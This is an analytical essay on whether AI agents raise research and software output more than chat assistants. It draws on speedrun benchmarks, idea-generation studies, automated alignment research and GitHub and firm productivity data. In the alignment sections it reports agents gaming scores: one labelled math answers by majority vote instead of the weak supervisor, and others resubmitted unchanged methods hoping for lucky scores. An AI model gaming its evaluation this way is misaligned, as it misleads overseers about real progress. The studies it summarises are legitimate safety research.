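In April 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models had made a piece of training code run about 52 times as fast. That result is compatible with a 1.5% gain on NanoGPT and 15% of the gain from SDPO, because the three improvements were measured from different starting points and against different standards.

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much the starting point matters even within a single task. The first 18 records made training about 14 times as fast for roughly $50,000 of labor, or $200 per 1% gain in speed. The next 2.3-fold speed-up cost about $200,000, or $2,500 per 1%. The early records mostly used techniques already developed elsewhere. A language model has probably learned many of these techniques, so it could achieve a large speed-up on unoptimized code but almost none starting from record 78.

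METR's attempt to start agents from an older record supports this. That record took five minutes, which left much more room for improvement, but METR found signs that the models' training data included later solutions. A large speed-up from an early starting point can therefore reflect memorized solutions as well as the model's ability to find improvements itself.

The figures are also calculated differently. Anthropic's is the original running time divided by the new one, while Epoch's is the agent's gain divided by the gain of a successful human paper. Anthropic's figure therefore doesn't measure how the agent compares with a human. A speed-up of 52 times would be decent but not remarkable if a good engineer could have made the code 60 times as fast in a day, and extraordinary if she could have made it only five times as fast.

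Agents also benefit when the score is clear and takes little compute to obtain. One NanoGPT training run takes 85.56 seconds on eight GPUs, or 0.19 GPU-hours, so InnovationEval's budget of 3,000 GPU-hours would allow nearly 16,000 runs. If testing a new training method takes 30 GPU-hours, the same budget allows only 100 tests. An agent that mostly makes small changes and keeps the ones that work will do much better with 16,000 tries than with 100, even if its ideas are equally good.

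METR acknowledges that testing agents on problems with a well-defined score and regular, easily verified progress can make them look more useful for research than they are. Much of AI research has no such score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the same criticism of most benchmarks and reports two case studies on research questions without such a score.

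Even a real 52-fold speed-up may not make a project much faster. If running the code takes 10% of the project's time, making it 52 times as fast reduces the total to 0.9 + 0.1 / 52, or about 90% of what it was, so the whole project goes 1.11 times as fast. The gain could be larger if faster code lets the researcher run experiments she wouldn't otherwise attempt.

### What unattended agents could add

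The NanoGPT results give a rough estimate of how much an unattended agent adds to a person's work. Someone who takes 16 hours to make a 1% improvement gains 2.5% in a 40-hour week on the speedrun. If GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 works alongside her for five days and adds 1% to 1.5%, the total is 1.4 to 1.6 times what she would achieve alone. Counting only the improvements the maintainer would accept reduces this to between 1.2 and 1.4 times.

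This is close to an upper bound for these models on this task if they work without supervision. It assumes she spends no time checking the agent's work and she and the agent don't find the same improvements. It also applies only to the first week, since a second run would have fewer easy improvements left.

To estimate how much an agent adds beyond chat, we have to compare a researcher's output using both with her output using chat alone. If chat raises her own weekly gain from 2.5% to 3%, and the agent adds another 1% to 1.5%, her total is 4% to 4.5%, or 1.3 to 1.5 times her output with chat alone. The 3% is an assumption, because no benchmark in this group measured what people achieved with chat. The human baseline may also already include some AI help, since some contributors to the speedrun used language models.

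Researchers can also work alongside their agents. METR suggests that people and agents together could do better than either alone, but cites its own 2025 trial as evidence that AI help can also slow people down. Working together is more common in practice. Staff at Anthropic told METR that research there advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An agent's InnovationEval score doesn't include the hours of debugging it can save such a researcher, even if it would fail the test.

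A high score can also exaggerate how much research would be lost if people were restricted to chat. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of the NanoGPT code. If relaying each one took a chat user three minutes, she would need more than 32 hours, so she wouldn't do it. But most of those variants were small changes to settings that didn't help. The agent made one of its best improvements, a rewritten data loader, after looking at how long each step of training took, and she could have pasted those timings into a chat window.

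## Case studies on open research questions, including alignment

Much research has no ready-made score like the training time in the NanoGPT speedrun. The researcher has to decide what to test, what result would settle the question, and when to give up on an approach. The available case studies of such work don't compare agents with chat directly, so they are only indirect evidence of the gap between the two. Some evaluate ideas that an AI wrote down, and others evaluate what agents produced alone.

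### Ideas on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared AI ideas with those of experts in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They paid 49 researchers to each propose a new prompting technique on one of seven topics, such as coding or safety. For each proposal, a system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote another on the same topic. A language model put all the proposals into the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which ones AI had written.

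Si and colleagues call their system an agent, but it ran no experiments. It searched for papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. A restriction to question-answering AI could allow nearly all of this, so the study effectively tests what such an AI can contribute.

Reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. When one of the researchers picked the best AI ideas by hand, the average novelty score rose to 5.81. The AI ideas scored lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but neither difference was significant.

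The experts probably didn't submit their best work. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI often repeated itself, and only about 200 of its 4,000 ideas per topic were distinct. Judging ideas on paper is also very unreliable. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half, the two groups agreed on whether an idea belonged at the top or the bottom only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

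### Carrying the ideas out

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers turned these proposals into finished projects. Each worked on a randomly assigned idea from a topic they preferred, without knowing whether a person (19 ideas) or an AI (24 ideas) had written it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and they spent an average of 103 hours each. Another 58 experts reviewed the resulting papers and code, also without knowing the source of the idea.

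| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. They ended up lower than the human scores, but that difference isn't significant if each idea counts once. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas on paper, but only weak evidence that those ideas were worse than the human ones.

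Chance may explain part of the fall, because unusually high or low ratings tend to move back toward the average when someone rates the same thing again. The AI ideas in the follow-up had scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness, while all the AI ideas in the original study averaged about 5.5. The human ideas in the follow-up had scored a little below the human average. This effect could account for up to about 0.8 of the 1.8-point difference between the two falls in effectiveness.

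Most of the rest probably comes from what reviewers could see. When they read only the proposal, they often assumed that the method would work. Once they saw results, they noticed that it barely beat a simple alternative, that the researcher had left out an important comparison, or that it needed too much computing. For six AI ideas, the researchers also replaced the proposed human raters with automatic scoring to save time and money, but leaving these six out didn't change the conclusions.

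Ratings of the ideas before and after testing correlated only weakly. A researcher can get plenty of ideas from a chat assistant, but nobody seems able to reliably pick out the good ones by reading them, and testing one AI idea took people about 94 hours. An agent that did most of that work would let her test more ideas. The ability to act may therefore matter for finding good ideas, even though an AI can write ideas without it.

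Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and studies of newer models have addressed somewhat different questions. For example, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the overall range of AI ideas with the range of ideas in published papers, instead of having experts rate individual ideas.

### Two research questions left to agents

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole projects. They gave agents the main question from each of two unpublished papers, then had researchers who had written those papers review the results as they would conference submissions. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same questions.

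One question was how a language model's "personas", the characters it can adopt, are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data going into a model for tables no longer resemble earlier data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, GPU time, web access and $3,000 for model fees. It could also send its drafts to AI reviewers.

The agents did all of the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The organizers fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Beforehand, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

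The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6. But they thought the agents had started well, with reasonable hypotheses similar to the authors' own early ones, and found a few minor results interesting.

### The errors behind the rejections

The most damaging errors came early. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and dismissed all of them within 14 hours. Both relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data, so a failed test was weak evidence against an approach. Suppose two of six approaches work, but a small test detects a working approach only 30% of the time. An agent that tests each approach once will dismiss both working ones 49% of the time.

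The agent working on tables then argued from its few failures that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this "a huge leap" and found no original positive contribution in the paper. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, thought the agent's choices of data and methods made little sense and that its main measure might be circular. Both reviewers complained that the writing hid what the agent had done.

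In about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the flaws that Africa and Nguyen later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, in case their scaffold had caused the earlier poor result. This agent found a realistic dataset, which was an improvement, but again ran tests that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

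Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Some of the organizers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. They disclose this and have published the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that is now public. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

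The agents did the work that a person using a chat assistant would have to do by hand, but failed mainly at decisions that she would make herself. A researcher who checked in after five hours could have told the agent to use a larger dataset and keep its other hypotheses. The rejections are strong evidence against leaving a whole project to these agents, but a researcher who supervises one could still gain a lot.

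### Agents on weak-to-strong supervision

Agents have done better on alignment problems where nobody knows the best method but the results can be measured. An early example is *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which describes an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce safety failures such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. The paper reports that the agent did better than methods that don't adjust based on their results.

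In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose the more ambitious problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. The motivation, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), is to find out whether models that help build their successors can also help align them.

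The measure is the share of the performance gap recovered, on the same kind of scale as RE-Bench. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 at best. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days, after 800 agent-hours that cost about $18,000.

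The comparison was unequal because the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and check their test scores as often as they liked. The agents' best method also worked on math and coding problems, but another good one failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top methods in Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't adapted it well enough.

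The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the math problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it could label answers without using the weak model. Someone had to catch this to keep the result from misleading people.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied a similar system to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. They first published the paper as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the narrower new title fits the evidence better.

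For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared survey of the literature, propose a training method, write the code, and train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result for the others to build on. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

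Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, the nth root of the product of all n shares. Shares of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 give about 0.49, but 0.9, 0.9 and 0 give zero, so a method had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero. The evaluation also disqualified methods that significantly harmed the model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

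The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They mostly worked in Petri too, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behavior over several turns of conversation. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of it consisted of resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and none of the methods in the main results came from cheating.

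In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The close scores don't mean that an agent nearly replaced Anthropic's full alignment training, which covers much more than these ten failures.

### Twenty-eight researchers with one try each

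Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and averaged 2.5 years. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. The organizers then implemented each idea, trained the model three times and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

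The human researchers' ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for harm to the model's other abilities.

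The researchers at Anthropic don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. The participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, who might produce better ideas with more time and stronger incentives. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

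The comparison still tells us something about the value of acting, because repeated testing seems to have mattered more than who had the idea. The agents did about as well in 30 further runs that each started from one of the human ideas as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method had the same core approach, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agents' version differed in its details, which they had been able to test.

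AI judges rated the agents' and humans' ideas about equally novel. The agents' winning method scored 39 out of 100 for novelty on sycophancy and 42 on power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. When the system accepted only proposals that a judge found surprising, the scores rose to 64 and 66. The more novel method did much better in the Petri audit on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

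A person with a chat assistant could also test and revise methods, but much more slowly. If each method took 15 minutes of her time, 150 methods would take 37.5 hours. Running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $128 in model fees, excluding GPUs, while one human idea cost up to $1,200.

She might not need all 150, though. On deception, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking did as well in the Petri audit as the winner, scoring 5.4 to the winner's 5.7 (lower is better). On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, a mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. A much shorter search might give most of the real benefit, although the mid-ranked methods also built on results the agents had shared.

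### Which alignment work requires acting

These experiments cover only some of what alignment researchers do. The following table sorts the work by what it requires.

| Kind of work | Example | Evidence | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | Training a model to resist jailbreaks | Agents did the engineering in every case study | High |
| Proving or deriving | Bounding how often a monitor can miss bad behavior | None from these case studies | Probably low |
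| Reading and criticizing | Finding the flaws in a research plan | AI reviewers raised many of the experts' objections | Low for arguments, higher for data and code |
| Choosing questions | Deciding which failure to study and how to measure it | Agents showed poor judgment on open questions | Mostly indirect |

The evidence for agents' advantage is strongest in running experiments, especially when each test is quick and the score is hard to game. As with the NanoGPT speedrun, the advantage should shrink as tests become slower, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that some alignment failures may appear only after a model has worked for days.

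For theoretical work, the case rests on reasoning alone. A chat assistant can write out a derivation, which the researcher checks by reading. If she uses a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, the AI benefits from trying again after each error. But ordinary software could pass those errors back to the AI in a fixed sequence, much as Agentless did with software tests. An agent would help more if the researcher also wanted simulations to search for counterexamples.

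Question answering may also be enough for much of the work of reading and criticizing papers. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues worked from the finished paper and still found many of its main flaws. But both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites earlier research in which AI reviews paid too much attention to technical validity and too little to novelty. Giving the reviewer tools wouldn't fix that. Tools help when criticism requires checking the data, as when the agent working on tables found that a surprising reversal of its result came from a statistical error.

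The evidence is mixed on whether giving agents different research directions helps. Wen and colleagues got better results when they gave each agent its own direction. But when Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave five agents five different human ideas about jailbreaks, the agents soon converged on the same family of methods and did no better. In both experiments, people had already made the more important choice of what to measure. When the agents optimized against a single benchmark for prompt injection, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it widened the gap by 11.9% on a third.

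Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment includes important tasks without clear criteria, where neither people nor agents can easily spot mistakes. Research on these tasks could look convincing but contain a systematic error, leading developers to believe wrongly that a system was safe. A faster agent may just produce more work that is hard to check. It could still help a researcher choose a question by running a small pilot experiment for each candidate, provided the researcher decides how large a pilot must be for its failure to count against the question.

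## Records of software work in repositories and firms

Records of ordinary software work cover hundreds of thousands of people over several years, whereas the case studies of AI in research cover only a handful of projects. The records also include the reviewing and releasing of software, which short experiments leave out. Unlike participants in the trials with and without AI, these people were not assigned their tools at random, so researchers have to infer the effect of agents from when each person or firm started using them.

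### Inferring an effect from the date of adoption

The usual method is difference-in-differences. It takes the change in output among people who adopted a tool and removes the change among people who didn't. If adopters went from 20 to 30 pull requests a month while non-adopters went from 10 to 12, output rose by 50% for adopters and 20% for non-adopters. The estimated uplift is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25.

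The method assumes that adopters would also have grown by 20% without the tool, though the two groups don't have to start at the same level. Researchers can check whether both groups were growing at the same rate before adoption, but not whether this would have continued. A developer might try an agent because she is starting a busy project, and the method would then count the project's extra work as an effect of the agent.

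Most of the studies use a staggered version, in which people adopt at different dates and those who haven't adopted yet serve as the comparison. A simple analysis also compares late adopters with early ones, which can bias the result. If the benefit grows with time, the early adopters are still speeding up, so the late adopters' gain looks too small.

People in the comparison group may also use chat in a web browser, which the records don't show. Such use is a problem for a study of whether AI helps at all, but it partly helps a comparison of agents with chat, because the baseline then includes some chat.

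*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) accounts better for busy projects by comparing firms whose GitHub contracts came up for review at different times, which affected when they adopted Copilot. A review date is less likely to depend on how much code a firm is about to write. However, the study measures hiring and employment, and the studies of agents' effect on output had no such natural experiment.

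### Three kinds of coding tool on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues compared agents with autocomplete by following more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's private data on Copilot use. People who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 got only autocomplete. Those who started with Claude Code or Copilot's agent mode in 2025 supervised an agent as it worked, and those who started with Codex or Copilot's separate coding agent could also leave an agent to work on its own.

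The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active in the preceding weeks and had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. They used the earlier year because non-adopters in 2025 might have been using agents privately. The table gives the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to each developer's earlier output. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

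| Measure | Autocomplete | Agent supervised live | Agent left to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

The last column counts only work that the agent submitted itself, so for people who used both, it adds to the middle column. It has no figure for releases because these agents can't publish them. But people include the agents' code in their own releases, so the 20% in the middle column probably includes some of the agents' contribution.

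Some accounts of the study say releases increased by 20% and others say 30%, and both figures are in the paper's May 2026 version. Supervised agents alone account for 20%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* gives 30%, which includes another 10% from autocomplete. The 180% increase in commits that the paper emphasizes is also a sum, of 36%, 109% and 34%.

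How to calculate agents' advantage over earlier tools depends on what their adopters used before. By 2025, many presumably already used autocomplete, chat or both. For them, the increase after adopting agents is the advantage over those tools. If adopters had used no AI, the advantage is the agents' effect divided by that of autocomplete.

| Measure | Supervised agents' lead if adopters already used other AI | Lead if they had used no AI |
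|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| Commits | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The first column of ratios is probably more accurate, and it is the study's closest comparison of agents with chat. In both columns, the lead is large for code but only 10% to 20% for releases.

### Reasons to discount the large figures

The percentages are averages across developers, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 20 to 32. Their average increase is 130%, but together they make only 67% more commits. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. Weighting the quarters by their earlier output lowers the average increase from 109% to roughly 70%. A full-time research engineer is probably more like the most active quarter.

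People may adopt tools when their projects are already busy, which would inflate the estimated effect of agents. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Docker's adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if that whole increase came from the timing of adoption, and the same bias affected the estimate for agents, supervised agents would still have raised commits by about 86%.

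Better models also account for some of the increase. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the effect declined and then leveled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were the newest models, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Researchers limited to chat would presumably also get some of that gain.

The figure for releases is less certain than the others because it covers only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting a tool. Claude Code's users published 29% more releases, while the increases were 1.3% for Copilot's agent mode and 0.2% for Codex, neither distinguishable from zero. Claude Code may have attracted developers who would have benefited more from any agent.

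### Why so little of the code reaches users

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with a model in which each stage of the work combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to publish. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of:

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

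The formula's numbers were chosen to fit the autocomplete results. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files. Repeating the calculation for commits, pull requests, projects and then releases gives a prediction of 1.09 times as many releases, close to the measured 1.10.

In this model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10%. Supervised agents raised them by twice that, which is consistent with the researchers' view that agents also help with later stages. The model's fit to the data is weak evidence, since it has two adjustable numbers and only five results to match.

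Releases can also understate progress, because a team that publishes a new version every month may keep doing so when each version contains twice as many improvements. But app store data suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spread of agents to about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat between 2024 and 2025, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

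### Assistants and agents in 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) estimates the effects of assistants and agents separately inside companies. It uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, on about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The assistants suggested code in the editor or through chat, so they are closer to question-answering AI than tools that only autocomplete code. The estimates below, from the August 2026 version, compare firms that had adopted a tool with firms that adopted it later or never.

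| Measure | Assistants | Agents | Agents' lead if both start from no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% | 1.16 |
| Commits | +9% | +20% | 1.10 |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% | 1.17 |
| Tasks and projects finished | Small, not significant | Small, not significant | Unknown |

If the firms that adopted agents already had assistants, the agents' lead in the first three rows would be between 1.20 and 1.30. These figures are well below those of Demirer and colleagues, partly because Chen and Stratton count a firm as having adopted a tool even if many of its engineers don't use it. If half of a firm's engineers use an agent and write 60% more code, for example, the firm's total rises by only 30%.

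The paper may also not fully separate assistants from agents. In a post for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton dated a firm's adoption of AI from its first business license for Copilot or Cursor. Both products later added agents, so if the paper dates the adoption of assistants in the same way, part of the effect it measures for assistants could come from agents.

Suproteem Sarkar's study of Cursor's agent apparently found a larger effect. Demirer and colleagues cite it and one other study for productivity gains of 35% to 40%. The other is probably the experiment with Copilot and OpenHands, whose result was 35 percentage points, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Demirer and colleagues also cite later work by Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi, in which Cursor users sent agents 44% more messages per week after the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. That figure measures the use of agents rather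 than output.

### How review limits the gain

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting tasks whose code had gone into use and completed projects or features. Agents did not clearly increase either, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The researchers also found no change in how long a typical task should take an engineer, which suggests that a shift to bigger tasks was not hiding an increase.

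They attribute the shortfall to code review, in which a colleague checks each change before it goes into the shared code. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments.

Suppose a team's reviewers have 50 hours a week and spend 30 minutes on each change, so they can review 100 changes a week. If agents raise the number submitted by 23%, from 100 to 123, the reviewers still finish 100 and the backlog grows by 23 every week. If the agents' code takes 35 minutes to review, they finish only 86, fewer than before the team had agents. The team could move engineers from writing to reviewing, but that would use up some of the time the agents saved.

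### Projects that already used AI editors

Agents should add less where people already get a lot of help from AI. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) tested this in open-source projects in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* In 401 projects, an agent was the first AI tool to leave a trace. Another 117 already contained settings files for an AI editor such as Cursor when they adopted an agent. They compared each group with similar projects that hadn't adopted agents.

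| Change after adopting agents | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3%, not significant |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6%, not significant |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +18% | +19%, not significant |
| Complexity of the code | +35% | +43% |
| Share of lines that are comments | +4%, not significant | +22% |

This result doesn't settle the question of agents versus chat, though it looks like evidence that agents add almost nothing for people who already have AI help. The settings files came from editors that had their own agents. Many of the 117 projects may therefore have moved from an agent that someone supervised in the editor to one that submitted its own pull requests. People who used ChatGPT in a browser left no such files, so some of them were probably in the other group, where commits rose by 36%.

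The estimate for projects that had already used an AI editor is also imprecise, with a 95% interval for commits from a fall of about 14% to a rise of 23%. These projects were also more popular, with a median of 423 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks) against 68 in the other group, and popular projects may be more careful about what they accept. Agarwal and colleagues included only projects with at least ten pull requests from agents, which may exaggerate the gains in both groups by leaving out projects that tried an agent and gave up.

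Counting code can be a misleading way to measure output, since complexity rose in both groups, including the one that didn't clearly produce more. But agents may not have caused all of the increase, because complexity in the projects with AI editors was already unusually high two months before they adopted agents.

### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the results using 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers. The developers started with Cursor and later mostly used Claude Code.

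By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose 2.31-fold. For AI itself, He and colleagues estimate a smaller effect, 1.46-fold, because their preferred method removes whatever changed for everyone in the same month. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who hadn't adopted yet, gave average increases of about 1.14-fold and 1.18-fold, neither significant at the usual threshold. The researchers think these estimates are too low because the methods remove some of AI's growing effect along with the monthly changes shared by all developers.

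The study counted a developer's first use of either Cursor or Claude Code as adoption, so none of these figures measures how much more developers get done with agents than with assistants. The increase still seems to reflect more work. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

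Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, but it kept growing and reached about twice its earlier level after nine months. This could be because developers learned to use the tools, the models improved, or people with more to do used AI more, but He and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

Demirer and colleagues favor better models over users' growing skill as the explanation for similar growth in their data. They point out that the effect of autocomplete didn't grow while its model stayed the same, but agents may take longer to learn. The explanation matters because a team restricted to question-answering AI couldn't use its skill with agents but could still use better models through chat.

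### Merging without reading

The company got around the review bottleneck mainly by having people review less. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

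The people who still reviewed code also wrote less about it. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality probably didn't fall sharply, but this measure doesn't count faults nobody has noticed.

The automated reviews may partly explain why this company's output rose while Chen and Stratton found no clear increase across firms. The company also had unusually favorable conditions for AI, with no spending limit and many new projects. It also counted pull requests, which come at an earlier stage than finished tasks.

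Open-source projects often merge AI-written code without much checking too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests people made with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to get a review, although the gap was narrowing. Reviewers appeared to focus on riskier changes. In projects that merged some work without review, 69% of agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes.

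Agents' work can move quickly through review in some studies and slowly in others. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it examined merged faster on average than people's, though those from four of the agents drew more comments. Easy tasks could account for some of that speed. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those written with AI took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

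### From software to findings

The records fairly consistently show that writing much more code leads to only a little more finished software. It is less clear whether the lead of agents over assistants also shrinks from written code to finished software. In Demirer and colleagues' data, it shrinks from at least 2.6 for lines of code to between 1.1 and 1.2 for releases. In Chen and Stratton's data, the lead is about the same for lines of code as for pull requests, and the results for finished work are too imprecise to calculate one.

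Some of what slows software work matters less in research. A researcher can usually run an experiment without a colleague approving the code, and she may never use that code again, so its complexity does less harm. Much research code is also new, which probably helps. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the gain wasn't significant. Agents' lead in experiments completed could therefore be closer to their lead in pull requests, a factor of about 1.2 to 1.7, than to their lead in releases.

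After an experiment has run, however, someone still has to work out what the result means. A mistaken conclusion about an AI system may go unnoticed until someone repeats the experiment, whereas broken software tends to produce error reports and complaints. A research team that, like the company, stopped reading much of its agents' work could produce more papers without learning more.

Human review of code may already be declining at some AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the code of 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among what the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, the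 share of pull requests that got a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

A research organization could assign some whole teams to use chat and others to use agents, then use its records to test whether agents' advantage over chat is smaller for findings than for code. It would count the experiments each team ran, the results it wrote up, and the claims that held when another team repeated the work. The last count would be the most informative but the hardest to collect, since a team might produce only a few such claims a year and checking each one could take weeks.

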